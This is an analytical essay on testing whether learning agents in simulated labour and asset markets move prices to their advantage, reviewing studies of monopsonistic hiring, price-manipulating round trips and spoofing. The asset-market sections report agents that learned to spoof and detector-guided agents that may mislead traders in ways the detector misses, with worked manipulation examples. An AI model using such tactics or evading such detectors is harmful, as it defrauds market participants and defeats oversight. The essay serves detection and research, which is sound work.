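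The experiment supports the correction. The agent under-hires, meaning that it posts fewer vacancies than a price-taker would to keep tightness and wages low. The mistake is understandable because a firm in this model can lower pay through opposite actions, either employing more workers, as the benchmark firm does, or posting fewer vacancies. The learning agent can use both effects, but the tightness effect is much stronger in a market where one firm posts every vacancy.

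The agent can over-hire and under-hire at the same time. It over-hires when its last worker produces less than the wage, and under-hires when it employs fewer people than the benchmark firm. At a tightness of 0.1, it employs fewer people than the benchmark firm, but its last worker still produces 0.683 for a wage of 0.695. At a tightness of 0.04, the last worker's product almost equals the wage, so over-hiring has practically disappeared.

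Someone testing a similar simulation who took the preprint's phrase literally would look for employment above the benchmark, find it below, and might conclude that the agent was not using its influence. A test that compared only the last worker's product with the wage would also fail, because its result is the same for the benchmark firm and for an agent at 0.1.

### Whether the agent misperceives its environment

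The learning firm is the only employer in Chen and Zhang's simulation. The program sets unemployment to one minus this firm's employment and calculates tightness from its vacancies alone. Chen states outright in a related paper that its version of the model has a single firm and a workforce of size one. Chen and Zhang attribute the low tightness to a "structural bias" that they trace to the agent's misperception of its environment, but their equations do not support this, because the agent is correct to learn that its vacancies determine tightness.

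The program does not match the economic model behind it, in which the other firms would keep hiring if one firm cut its vacancies, and labour-market tightness would stay the same. More training or better information would only bring the agent closer to the optimum for a firm with full influence over the market, so it would not become a price-taker.

Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics*, describe the two problems in general terms. In a mean field game, each member of a very large population chooses its best action while treating a summary of everyone's behaviour (the mean field) as fixed, and the resulting choices must reproduce that summary. In mean field control, a single planner chooses one policy for the entire population and accounts for how that policy changes the summary. The two problems can have different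 solutions even when they share the same costs and rules of motion. Angiuli and colleagues also show that a single learner can reach either solution, depending on how quickly the summary responds during learning, with a fast response leading to the planner's solution.

Chen and Zhang's program fits that second case, because tightness responds to the agent within the same quarter. The population here consists of firms, so the planner maximises their average profit and counts workers' pay only as a cost. The agent has learned to act like a hiring cartel, posting the number of vacancies that all employers would choose if they agreed on a common number. A planner concerned with everyone's welfare would choose very differently. The benchmark's identical firms could all earn more by hiring less together, but no small firm gains by cutting its hiring alone.

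### Whether the wage rule suits a sole employer

The agent correctly learns its influence in the simulation, but the simulation may misrepresent how a sole employer would set pay. Chen's related paper derives the tightness term in the wage equation, ηcθ, from the worker's chance of finding another job and receiving a share of the gains from it. In a simulation with one firm, the only job the worker could find is at the same firm.

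Jarosch, Nimczik and Sorkin (2019) point out in *Granular Search, Market Structure, and Wages* that a large firm in an otherwise standard search model "competes with itself", because its own future vacancies improve the alternatives of the workers it is bargaining with. Their model removes those vacancies from the worker's alternatives by assuming that, if negotiations fail, the firm won't hire the worker later in the same spell of unemployment. A larger employer then pays less because its workers have fewer alternatives.

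An employer of this kind has little reason to restrict hiring because it can pay less without making jobs scarce. Jarosch and colleagues find that, to a first approximation, its market power affects wages but not employment. They cite evidence from American hospital mergers, after which employers reduced wages but not employment. In their model, a firm's size affects what its workers could get elsewhere, whereas in Stole and Zwiebel's, a firm changes its size to affect what its workers add to output. In the published version of the paper, this kind of market power lowers Austrian wages by about 2.6 per cent, far less than the 16 per cent fall in Chen and Zhang's model, as one would expect in a country with many employers.

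Removing the tightness term from Chen and Zhang's wage equation, with everything else unchanged, gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on it. If unemployed income stays at its benchmark level, a sole employer's steady-state profit peaks at a tightness of about 0.33, with unemployment between 4 and 5 per cent. If unemployed income follows the wage, profit peaks at about 0.54, with unemployment slightly below 4 per cent. Under the original equation, unemployment at the full-influence optimum is 10 per cent. Without the term, the firm still has some reason to limit vacancies, because its vacancies compete with one another for applicants, but it no longer needs unemployment to hold down pay.

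The original wage equation also assumes price-taking less visibly. To value a future job, the derivation uses the benchmark firm's hiring condition, under which an additional worker next quarter is worth (1 + r)c/q. An employer that restricts hiring to hold down wages values an additional worker more highly. At the full-influence optimum, the value is about 20 times what the formula gives, or about 7 times if q cannot exceed 1. The agent therefore bargains under a wage rule derived for a firm that behaves differently. Studying a genuine sole employer would require deriving the wage again, with no rival jobs in the worker's alternatives and with the employer's own valuation of its workers.

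## Tests that show whether an agent is moving the market

Chen and Zhang could diagnose their agent because the model is small enough to solve by hand. In a larger simulation, the builder has to test for influence. The tests below first examine the simulation to find out whether an agent could move the market, then examine the trained agent to find out whether it does.

### Trace the path from action to reward

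A researcher can draw each variable as a node and add an arrow wherever the code uses one variable to calculate another. They can then look for a path from the agent's action through a market variable to the agent's reward.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such graphs to define an instrumental control incentive. Let U be the agent's total reward, and let X_d be the value a variable X would take if the agent made some other decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

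E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U].

Only X and whatever depends on it respond to the alternative decision. In the one-employer example, the employer earns the most, 54, by hiring six workers at a wage of 8. Hiring nine would have raised the wage to 11. Keeping six workers but paying 11 would leave a profit of 102 − 66 = 36. Because this differs from 54, the employer has an incentive to control the wage. If the program replays a fixed wage, the alternative decision doesn't change the wage, so the employer has no such incentive.

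Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows this incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to the reward. Chen and Zhang's program has several:

- vacancies → tightness → wage → profit
- vacancies → tightness → chance of filling a vacancy → employment → profit
- vacancies → employment → wage → profit
- vacancies → employment → unemployment → next quarter's tightness → wage → profit

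The benchmark firm can also affect the wage through its employment, and it over-hires to lower pay. An incentive to move the wage therefore doesn't show that an agent has departed from the benchmark, but an incentive to move tightness does. The agent can also move tightness through unemployment, which is easy to miss. If a builder replaces the agent's vacancies with a fixed market total but still calculates unemployment as one minus the agent's employment, the agent can still lower tightness by hiring less.

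This test requires some careful reading but no training. The theorem covers a single decision, so the builder should treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision and draw separate nodes for each quarter to keep the graph free of loops. A path can mislead because it shows only that some set of equations with this structure would create an incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is and that a missing arrow makes the conclusion wrong.

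### Nudge the action and measure the response

Researchers can measure the strength of a path from an agent's action to a market variable by running two copies of the simulation, changing the action slightly in one, and comparing the variable in the two. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use such paired copies to audit learning agents in simulated pricing and trading markets. They give both copies the same random draws, so any difference between them comes from the changed action.

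The figures for the labour-market model in the rest of this section are calculated from Chen and Zhang's published parameters, with unemployed income at 60 per cent of the going wage. At the benchmark, posting 1 per cent more vacancies raises tightness by 1 per cent in the same quarter and the wage by about 0.2 per cent. If the firm keeps posting the extra vacancies, unemployment also falls and tightness ends up 1.6 per cent higher, so a one-quarter test understates the firm's influence.

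The starting point matters even more. At a tightness of 0.1, where the trained agent settled, the same nudge raises the wage by only 0.03 per cent, because tightness contributes almost nothing to pay at that level. A builder who nudged only the trained agent might conclude that its influence was negligible, when the agent had already used most of it. The nudge should therefore start from the benchmark too.

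Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's power over a population as the average change it can cause with its most effective action, so testing any single action gives only a lower bound. They also prove that a firm with little of this power can gain little by steering people, and they compare such a firm to a price-taker. Their proof concerns prediction errors, but similar reasoning gives a quick upper bound on the gain here. Tightness can fall by at most 0.78, and each unit of tightness adds about 0.2 to the firm's wages, so slackening the market can save the firm at most roughly 0.16 a quarter. Benchmark profit is only 0.168, so the potential gain is large enough to justify more demanding tests.

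The nudge takes minutes. It shows that the agent has influence, but an agent may have influence without using it.

### Freeze the market variable and retrain

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently, and proposes this adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence. A researcher can apply the test by holding market tightness constant whatever the agent does, training a new agent under that condition, and comparing its policy with the original agent's.

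The agent has to be retrained because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a learned policy generally won't adapt after training, when its parameters no longer change. Chen and Zhang's agent observes only employment and unemployment, so it could not detect that tightness had stopped responding. The new agent also needs an empty replay memory, because the old memory holds up to 100,000 steps in which tightness did respond.

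The result of this test depends on the value at which tightness is frozen. At the benchmark's 0.78, a well-trained price-taker should employ about 0.967 of the labour force. Chen and Zhang ran a similar test, holding tightness fixed during each round of training and updating it between rounds. Tightness settled above 0.78 instead of near 0.1, which is strong evidence that the agent's influence had caused the slack market. They attribute the overshoot to the treatment of hiring costs, but unemployed income that follows the firm's own wage would also raise tightness.

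Freezing tightness at the learned value of 0.1 tests whether the agent was holding back to keep the market slack. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a behavioural definition of intention that works the same way. An agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good once it were guaranteed to produce that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

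If the market is sure to stay slack, the firm has no reason to restrict hiring. At a tightness of 0.1, a price-taker would want to hire several times the entire labour force, so the retrained agent should expand until it reaches the program's limit. If it still employs about 93 per cent, something else was restraining it. Employment is a better guide than vacancies here because vacancies fill so quickly at this tightness that employing everyone takes only 0.0077 vacancies a quarter, compared with 0.0071 before retraining.

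This test requires a new training run for each combination of frozen value and random seed, so two values and five seeds require ten runs. It can also mislead, because profit barely changes with employment when tightness is frozen. With tightness frozen at 0.78, a price-taker that employs 0.80 of the labour force instead of 0.967 loses less than 2 per cent of its profit. But dividing its vacancies by the number of unemployed workers gives a tightness of about 0.1, the same as the manipulating agent's. Slightly imprecise training can therefore produce the most visible sign of manipulation, low tightness, in an agent that has no influence on the market. Profit distinguishes the two agents, at about 0.166 for the imprecise price-taker and 0.30 for the manipulator.

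### Compare reward with both benchmarks

Let R be the trained agent's profit, R_P the price-taking profit and R_F the profit at the full-influence optimum. A convenient score is

(R − R_P) / (R_F − R_P).

A price-taker scores 0 and an agent that fully exploits its influence scores 1. A score clearly above 0 suggests that the agent is moving the market, and a negative score suggests that learning has failed. At a tightness of 0.1, the score is about 0.96.

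A score above 1 should be impossible in a steady state, so it points to a mistake. One common cause is that the optimum and the simulation use different limits. For example, the optimum is 0.291 when the chance of filling a vacancy is capped at 1, but the agent can earn 0.304 in a program without that cap. The other common cause is measuring too early. If the benchmark firm suddenly stops posting vacancies, the wage drops at once while nearly all its workers remain, so it earns about 0.33 that quarter. No steady policy earns that much, and the firm's profit will fall as its workforce shrinks. The builder should therefore switch off exploration and wait for employment to settle before measuring reward.

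The comparison takes little computation if the builder can calculate both profits directly. In a large simulation, finding R_F may require a second optimisation, and an error in that optimisation distorts the score.

Even an accurate score doesn't show how an agent earned its reward. Tran and Yu trained small language models to trade, and in one market condition the models' profits reached 1.15 times the competitive level, as high as a cartel's. But the models did not react when a rival deviated, and they traded the same way when alone. They had only learned to order an amount equal to the asset's value as given in their prompt.

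A high reward doesn't show precisely which policy an agent has learned. Naidu and Dube found that profit varies less near the best wage when employers have monopsony power, so firms can miss that wage by a moderate amount and lose little profit.

### Measure the gap between product and wage

The textbook sign of monopsony is a worker who produces more than he earns. In the one-employer example, the sixth worker produces 14 and earns 8, while under price-taking the two amounts are equal. This gap is quick to compute, but it is misleading in Chen and Zhang's model because of over-hiring.

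| Amount per quarter | Benchmark firm | Agent at a tightness of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last worker's product | 0.674 | 0.683 |
| Wage | 0.831 | 0.695 |
| Product less wage | −0.157 | −0.012 |
| Saving on everyone's pay | 0.169 | 0.171 |
| Hiring charge | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Product less wage, plus saving, less charge | 0 | 0.155 |

The simple gap is negative in both columns, so neither firm looks like a monopsonist, but this gap omits the saving on everyone's pay that causes over-hiring. Adding that saving and subtracting the hiring charge gives the last row, which is zero for a price-taker. The trained agent stops hiring when a price-taker facing the same tightness would still gain 0.155 a quarter from another worker.

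The corrected measure is only as accurate as the wage equation it uses. It is also positive for any agent that hires too little, including one that has learned badly, so it has to be read together with the reward comparison.

Economists who study real employers often measure how quits respond to wages instead. Naidu and Dube describe research in which they and a colleague used Oregon records to compare workers who left the same firm for jobs with different pay, and tracked how soon those workers quit again. In Chen and Zhang's simulation, 1.44 per cent of jobs end each quarter whatever the wage, so this method would wrongly suggest that even the benchmark firm has extreme monopsony power.

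### Look for profitable deviations

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2024), in *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents*, test this in a simulated economy where households, firms, a central bank and a government all learn. They measure regret, the most an agent could gain by switching to another strategy while everyone else's stays the same, and add it up across agents:

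total regret = Σᵢ [ max U_i(alternative strategy, others) − U_i(current strategy, others) ].

One study compared agents that learn independently with agents trained by Policy Space Response Oracles, a method that repeatedly trains a new best response to the strategies found so far. Policy Space Response Oracles produced lower total regret, meaning that agents could gain less by switching strategies. However, the study measured regret only against strategies that one of the two methods had found, so an untested strategy might still have done better. The method also needs much more computation as it runs, because the number of new strategy combinations to simulate grows with the cube of the number of rounds, and the study stopped after eight rounds.

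Low regret does not show that agents take prices as given. A sole employer that makes full use of its influence on the market has no regret, because it has already found its best policy. One can test for a competitive equilibrium by asking whether an added firm, too small to affect the market, would copy the trained agent. In Chen and Zhang's model, at a tightness of 0.1, such a firm could raise its profit from 0.30 to about 0.54 by growing to roughly six times the agent's size. At the benchmark, it could gain nothing. This test needs no further training, because tightness and unemployed income are fixed for the small firm, so the builder can solve the firm's problem directly.

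An agent that has learned to move the market cannot raise its own profit by changing its policy, but a firm too small to move the market could earn more by departing from that policy. If the agent could also raise its own profit substantially, it has not finished learning.

The size of the gain from a deviation matters, as well as whether it is positive. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested pairs of learning firms by making one of them change its price for a single period. When no threat of punishment supported high prices, a deviation typically raised profit by only hundredths of a per cent. Counting every such gain as a failed equilibrium test would exaggerate the distance from equilibrium. Random demand makes small gains even harder to measure. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) averaged over a thousand simulations to test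 whether a deviation was profitable.

### Rule out the lookalikes

Researchers should train the same learner on a problem with a known answer before interpreting any of these results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, note that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance. They therefore test learners in extremely simple environments, where these explanations are unlikely. The one-employer example can serve the same purpose, because a sound learner should choose nine workers when the program replays a wage of 11 and six when the wage responds.

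Krueger and colleagues also found that changing how a learner is trained can expose an incentive it previously ignored. This happened when they added population-based training, which replaces the weakest of several learners with copies of the strongest. Something similar could happen if a builder freezes tightness during training and then picks the run with the highest closed-loop profit, since this favours policies that happen to slacken the market.

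Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can converge on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign. A useful check is to start new runs from the benchmark policy. An agent that benefits from its influence on the market should move away from the benchmark in every run, whereas stuck agents tend to end up with different policies depending on where they started.

An agent that explores too little may keep mistaken estimates of the value of actions it rarely tries. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) traces some apparently collusive behaviour to this problem, and shows that the behaviour disappears in a class of algorithms that update the estimates for all actions at the same speed. In *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), identical learners with no randomness always end up colluding in the long run, while a broad class of learners that keep experimenting never do.

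Tran and Yu found a similar effect among simple learning programs in their trading market. The programs cut their trading 86 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel's, although a trader could have gained by trading more and its rival would not have reacted. Programs that valued only the current period traded even less, so the threat of retaliation could not explain the restraint. The programs had stopped placing large orders after random noise made those orders look unprofitable. More exploration should remove this kind of restraint, but it should help an agent with real influence on the market find its optimum.

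**Coding errors.** Changing the unit of currency is an easy way to check for errors. In Chen and Zhang's model, doubling both productivity and the vacancy cost should double wages and profits and leave employment unchanged. If employment changes, either the code has an error or the algorithm is sensitive to the size of its rewards. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, an untrained language model went from pricing far above the monopoly level to pricing almost exactly at it, so a test using only the higher prices would have made it look like a skilled monopolist.

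**Unrealistic simulator behaviour.** An agent may profit from a situation that is impossible outside the simulator, such as hiring almost two workers per vacancy. Researchers can test for this by recording the range of every variable, restricting any that take impossible values, and retraining the agent. In Chen and Zhang's model, the full-influence profit stays far above the benchmark when the chance of filling a vacancy is capped at 1, so the flaw accounts for only part of the gain from influence.

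### Match the symptom to the next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward well above the price-taking benchmark | Market influence | Freeze the market variable and retrain |
| Reward below the benchmark, with different results in each run | Poor convergence | Train on the one-employer example, then start from the benchmark policy |
| Reward above the full-influence optimum | Coding error, wrong optimum or measurement before employment settles | Run for longer, then recalculate one period's reward by hand |
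| Tightness far from the benchmark but reward close to it | Imprecise training where profit is flat | Compare employment across more seeds |
| Hiring stays low after freezing tightness at its learned value and retraining | Too little exploration or a fixed habit | Increase exploration and repeat |
| Hiring exceeds the benchmark after freezing tightness at 0.78 | Another variable, such as unemployed income, still follows the agent | Nudge the action and list every variable that moves |
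| Last worker produces less than the wage | Over-hiring, with or without influence over tightness | Add the saving on pay and subtract the hiring charge |
| Agent cannot gain by deviating, but a small firm could | Market influence | Compare reward with the full-influence optimum |
| Employment changes with the unit of currency | Coding error or sensitivity to reward size | Check the equations, then rescale the reward |
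| A probability above 1 or another impossible value | Unrealistic simulator behaviour | Restrict the variable and retrain |

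## Detecting manipulation in simulated asset markets

Excess profit is easier to identify in simulated asset markets than in the labour-market model, where a firm that takes wages as given still makes a profit that the builder must calculate for comparison. In an asset market, a trader can make a round trip, a series of purchases and sales that returns it to its starting position. A price-taker that knows nothing about the asset's value expects to earn nothing from a round trip if the price has no predictable movement of its own. Under these conditions, any expected profit must come from the trader's own effect on the price.

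Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), define price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. This is narrower than the definition used so far because it excludes a trader who buys slowly to get a better price on shares it keeps, as a monopsonist does with labour.

### How a round trip can make money

Price impact is the change in price that an order causes. Permanent impact carries over to the prices of all later trades, while temporary impact affects only the price of the order itself.

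Suppose an order for n shares permanently moves the price by √n and executes at the average of the prices before and after. A trader buys four shares one at a time, then sells all four in one order.

| Order | Price before | Price after | Price per share | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 | 100 | 101 | 100.5 | −100.5 |
| Buy 1 | 101 | 102 | 101.5 | −101.5 |
| Buy 1 | 102 | 103 | 102.5 | −102.5 |
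| Buy 1 | 103 | 104 | 103.5 | −103.5 |
| Sell 4 | 104 | 102 | 103 | +412 |

A trader buys four shares in separate purchases, which raise the price from 100 to 104, then sells them all at once, which lowers it by only 2. The trader pays 408 and receives 412, for a profit of 4. If price impact were linear, at 1 per share, the sale would return the price to 100 and the trader would break even.

Temporary impact reduces the gain. If each share in an order of n shares trades at a price 0.1n worse, the round trip costs an extra 2 and still earns 2. At 0.3n it loses 2, but a smaller version is profitable. Buying a quarter of a share four times and then selling one share in a single order earns 0.125, because temporary costs fall faster than the gain as orders get smaller. Without fixed fees or a minimum order size, this kind of temporary impact never removes the opportunity.

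Huberman and Stanzl prove that if price impact stays the same over time, only linear permanent impact rules out price manipulation. Temporary impact can take more general forms. If impact changes over time, even linear impact can be exploited. In one of their examples, each share traded moves the price by 1 in the first two periods and by nothing in the third. Starting from a price of 10, a trader can buy one share at 11 and another at 12, then sell both at 12 in the third period for a profit of 1.

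Real price impact also fades. In *No Arbitrage and Market Impact*, Gatheral (2008) considers impact that grows with the trading rate v as v^δ and fades with time t as t^(−γ). To rule out profits from buying very slowly and selling quickly, γ + δ must be at least 1. Gatheral cites estimates of about 0.4 for γ and 0.6 for δ, which puts real markets close to this limit. In a simulator with a small δ and impact that never fades, the sum is well below 1, so an agent can exploit the strategy.

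### A learning agent that manipulates the price

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a market of this kind and tested whether a learning agent would exploit it. They used a version of the Almgren–Chriss model, a standard description of how a trader's orders move the price. If v_t is the number of shares bought at step t, negative for a sale, then

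S_t = S_(t−1) + f(v_t) + σξ_t, where f(v) = θ · sign(v)|v|^δ.

S is the market price, ξ is random noise and σ is its size, or volatility. The trader pays S_(t−1) + κv_t per share. The simulation has 21 steps, with δ = 0.1, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003. Because δ is very low, a large order moves the price hardly more than a small one.

The trader must finish with no shares. Its expected profit is

E[X] = −[ Σ f(v_t) × (all later trades) + κ Σ v_t² ].

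The first sum is how much each trade's permanent impact changes the cost of later trades, and the second is the cost of temporary impact.

Tsaknaki and colleagues computed two benchmarks using the true parameters. One allows only two trading speeds, buying at one and then selling at the other. Their formulas give a best plan of buying about 0.18 shares in each of the first 18 steps and selling about 1.1 in each of the last three, for an expected profit of about 0.0010. The other benchmark lets every trade differ. This problem has many local maxima, so they ran a numerical optimiser from 500 random starting points and kept the best result.

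The learning agent used DDPG, the same algorithm used by Chen and Zhang's firm, and observed only its holdings, the time and the price. After 500 training episodes, it bought during the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last step, when it had to close its position.

The competing method used the correct equations but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated purchases, each executed at a constant speed. It then optimised as if the estimates were exact. Tsaknaki and colleagues repeated this procedure 100 times because the estimates varied so much. They tested each strategy on 1,000 new simulations.

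| Average profit, in units of 0.0001 | σ = 0.0168 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds, true parameters | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Numerical optimum, true parameters | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Estimates from 5,000 purchases | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Estimates from 500 purchases | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |

The agent's profit was statistically significant at the two lower volatilities (p = 0.01 and p = 0.001), but only about a fifth of the numerical optimum's. The agent beat the rival with 500 purchases at every volatility. It beat the rival with 5,000 purchases at σ = 0.003 but lost to it at σ = 0.002, where the estimates were more accurate.

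Estimation errors were large. At σ = 0.003, 500 purchases gave an estimate of 0.79 for δ, whose true value is 0.1. Overestimating δ makes a trader cautious, so the heavy losses probably came from underestimating κ, the temporary impact, which leads a trader to trade far too much. The standard error of the κ estimate was as large as κ's true value. The comparison was also uneven, because the agent could choose its own trades and observe the results, while the rival saw only steady purchases.

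Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that high volatility prevents manipulation, but their formula for expected profit does not contain the volatility, σ. Volatility makes the parameters harder to learn and the profit harder to detect. At σ = 0.0168, even the two-speed benchmark, whose expected profit is known to be positive, would need roughly 75,000 test runs to show a clearly significant profit. Someone who controls the simulator can avoid needing so many runs by recording the agent's orders and replaying them with the noise switched off.

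Tsaknaki and colleagues meant the highest volatility to be the realistic one. They derived it from Microsoft's share price and scaled it to the duration of a typical large order. But their simulation applies this whole-order figure at each of the 21 steps. Spreading it over the steps would give about 0.0037 per step, close to the value in the middle column.

The reward raises a more serious doubt about what the agent learned. In the paper it is S_t v_t − κv_t², so buying increases the reward even though it costs cash. Tsaknaki and colleagues use this formula to explain why the agent bought first, and when they reversed the sign of the first term, it sold first. Either direction can be profitable, because the mirror image of a strategy has the same expected profit. But the agent may have bought because the reward favoured buying, without learning anything about its effect on the price. That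 could still be profitable, because in this market buying any constant amount below about 0.14 shares at each of 20 steps and then selling everything makes money on average.

A control run with linear impact would help to distinguish an agent that had learned to exploit its price impact from one that was following the reward's bias. With δ = 1 and the other parameters unchanged, every round trip has an expected loss of 0.00025 times the sum of its squared trades. The first agent should therefore stop trading, while the second would continue to buy. Tsaknaki and colleagues do not report such a run.

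The experiment therefore shows that a standard learner can learn a profitable round trip after a few hundred episodes in a simulator that permits one. It is not evidence that real markets permit one, because the simulator uses a permanent impact function that Huberman and Stanzl had already shown to be exploitable. *Direct Estimation of Equity Market Impact* (Almgren, Thum and colleagues, 2005) reports non-linear impact in real orders from Citigroup's trading desks, but its 3/5 power law describes temporary impact, which can be non-linear without making manipulation possible.

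### An informed trader and a naive market maker

Profit alone is no longer evidence of manipulation when a trader has private information. *Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Financial Markets*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course project by Peng Liu, Xiangyu Sun, Yiqiao Sun and Yize Wang (12 December 2025), studies such a trader. The simulated asset pays an unknown amount at the end of each episode, and the learning trader receives an accurate but imperfect signal of this amount. At each step it buys or sells 100 or 200 shares, or does nothing, and its reward is its final gain in wealth. A second trader places random orders.

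Both trade with a market maker, a dealer who continuously quotes prices for buying and selling. This one is naive in that it follows a fixed rule and does not learn. It raises its reference price after net buying and lowers it after net selling, by an amount proportional to

tanh(net orders / (3 × base size)).

The tanh function flattens as orders grow, so a large order moves the price less per share than a small one. As its holdings change, the market maker also shifts its buying and selling prices and widens the gap between them.

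Over 3,000 training episodes, the agent's average reward rose and settled at a positive level. Prices ended closer to the asset's true value, though a gap remained. The trained agent buys when its signal is moderately above the market price and sells when the signal is moderately below, but stops adding to a position that is already large. It also tends to sell after two consecutive price falls and to buy when a rise follows a fall. In one test episode, it made a profit of about 30 per cent.

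When the signal is very far from the price, the agent does not place its largest order. Liu and colleagues interpret this as hiding, in which the agent holds back to avoid moving the price and revealing its information. That is plausible, but the market maker does not try to identify informed traders, and its reference price moves less per share for large orders. The agent may instead be avoiding the worse prices that a large order gets after using up the market maker's best quote. It may also have seen too few extreme signals in training to learn what to do.

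The design cannot separate profit due to information from profit due to price impact. To separate them, a researcher could retrain the agent with a signal unrelated to the asset's value and require it to finish with no shares. Any remaining expected profit would come from manipulation as Huberman and Stanzl define it. The tanh rule makes permanent price impact non-linear, so such manipulation is possible in principle, although the gap between buying and selling prices might cost the agent more than it could gain.

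Liu and colleagues also tested whether an outside observer could detect informed trading from public quotes, but only in a different market where two market makers were learning too. They trained a classifier to distinguish episodes in which the trader's signal was informative from those in which it was not. Its accuracy was about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and removing the trader's orders did not improve it. They conclude that private information leaves no trace in public data.

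That conclusion is too strong, since another classifier might succeed where this one failed. A useful check would be to run the same classifier on data where informed trading is known to be visible, such as each trader's orders. The result also does not apply to the naive market maker. An observer who knew its fixed rule could infer net orders from changes in its quotes, and several consecutive steps of buying would suggest an informed trader. The observer still could not tell whether the trader was profiting from its information or from its effect on the price.

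### Learning to spoof

A trader can also move prices without trading. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others see false demand or supply. Researchers have studied it with reinforcement learning for over a decade. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled what encourages traders to spoof. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that this line of work gave agents ready-made manipulative actions, so the agents learned only when to use them.

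Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, gave each learning agent ordinary actions, such as buying, selling, placing an order slightly below the market price and cancelling it. The simulated market contained about a thousand other traders. Ten of them predicted prices from the order book, the list of offers waiting to trade, which made them vulnerable to spoofing, the practice of placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling them. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its behaviour to train a detector, which scores a sequence of 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). The detector guided two of the learning agents. A high score reduced one agent's reward for a profitable sale and made the other agent less likely to take the suspicious action.

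| Learning agent | Detector score | Average daily profit | Loss to order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot place waiting orders or cancel | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Guided through its reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Guided through its choice of actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

The unrestricted agent discovered spoofing although Byrd had trained it only to maximise profit. Byrd concludes that the guided agents learned to make money without spoofing. However, they earned about 50 times as much as the restricted agent, and the order-book traders' losses were nearly 50 times as large. The guided agents may have misled those traders in ways the detector missed, and Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only prevent behaviour that the detector can detect.

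How far this applies to real markets depends on whether real traders respond to the order book as the simulated ones do. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) examined this using Nasdaq data from April 2023. An offer to sell Apple shares at the best available price had a 10 per cent chance of trading within a second when sell orders dominated the book, and 19 per cent when buy orders did. A trader who wants to sell could therefore benefit from first placing a large buy order and cancelling it.

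Cartea and colleagues derived, without training an agent, conditions under which a market maker's best policy includes this sequence, so any algorithm that finds that policy will spoof. Every stock they examined met the conditions, provided the market maker was sufficiently willing to hold unsold shares. Their analysis is closer to real markets than Byrd's simulation, but their main model assumes that a large order always tilts the book and that traders respond to a false imbalance as they do to a genuine one. They find that the conditions still hold if a large order is only reasonably likely to tilt the book, but data on ordinary trading cannot confirm that traders respond to false and genuine imbalances alike.

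Detecting spoofing in real markets is difficult because public data do not identify who placed each order. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) uses detailed order data to study real-time detection on cryptocurrency exchanges. US law defines spoofing by the intention to cancel an order, and Byrd suggests that an algorithm that accidentally learned to spoof might not break the law.

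A simulator's builder knows who placed every order and does not have to establish intent. The builder can rerun the market with the same random draws and the same agent trades, but without the orders the agent later cancelled. If other traders then offer the agent worse prices, its cancelled orders were moving the market in its favour.

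## Deciding whether market influence is an error or a finding

Tests can establish that an agent moves the market, but whether the builder should remove that influence depends on the study's claims. If these include reproducing a competitive equilibrium, the influence is an error, however realistic it may be, because the results no longer describe the intended model. Otherwise, the influence is a finding if the firm being modelled would plausibly have it.

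By this rule, the sole employer's market influence in Chen and Zhang is an error, because their economic model describes many small firms. Researchers could use almost the same program to study a town with one large employer, but they would need to derive the wage equation again.

Some software makes the builder choose in advance whether firms can influence the market. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation platform with four types of firm: price-takers, monopolists, a few strategic competitors, and many firms selling differentiated products. It recommends price-taking firms for 21 of its 25 sample problems, including every problem on pensions, taxes and monetary policy. Strategic competitors appear in a problem about algorithmic collusion. A firm that learned to raise prices would be the subject of that study, but it would distort the results of a study of pensions.

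A plausible influence must also be realistic in size, and it shouldn't depend on customers or rivals repeating mistakes that real ones would soon correct. This last condition is hard to meet in an agent-based model, which simulates many separate firms and households that usually follow fixed behavioural rules. A learning firm in such a model can profit from its market position, from weaknesses in the rules, or from both.

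### One learner among ninety-nine rule-followers

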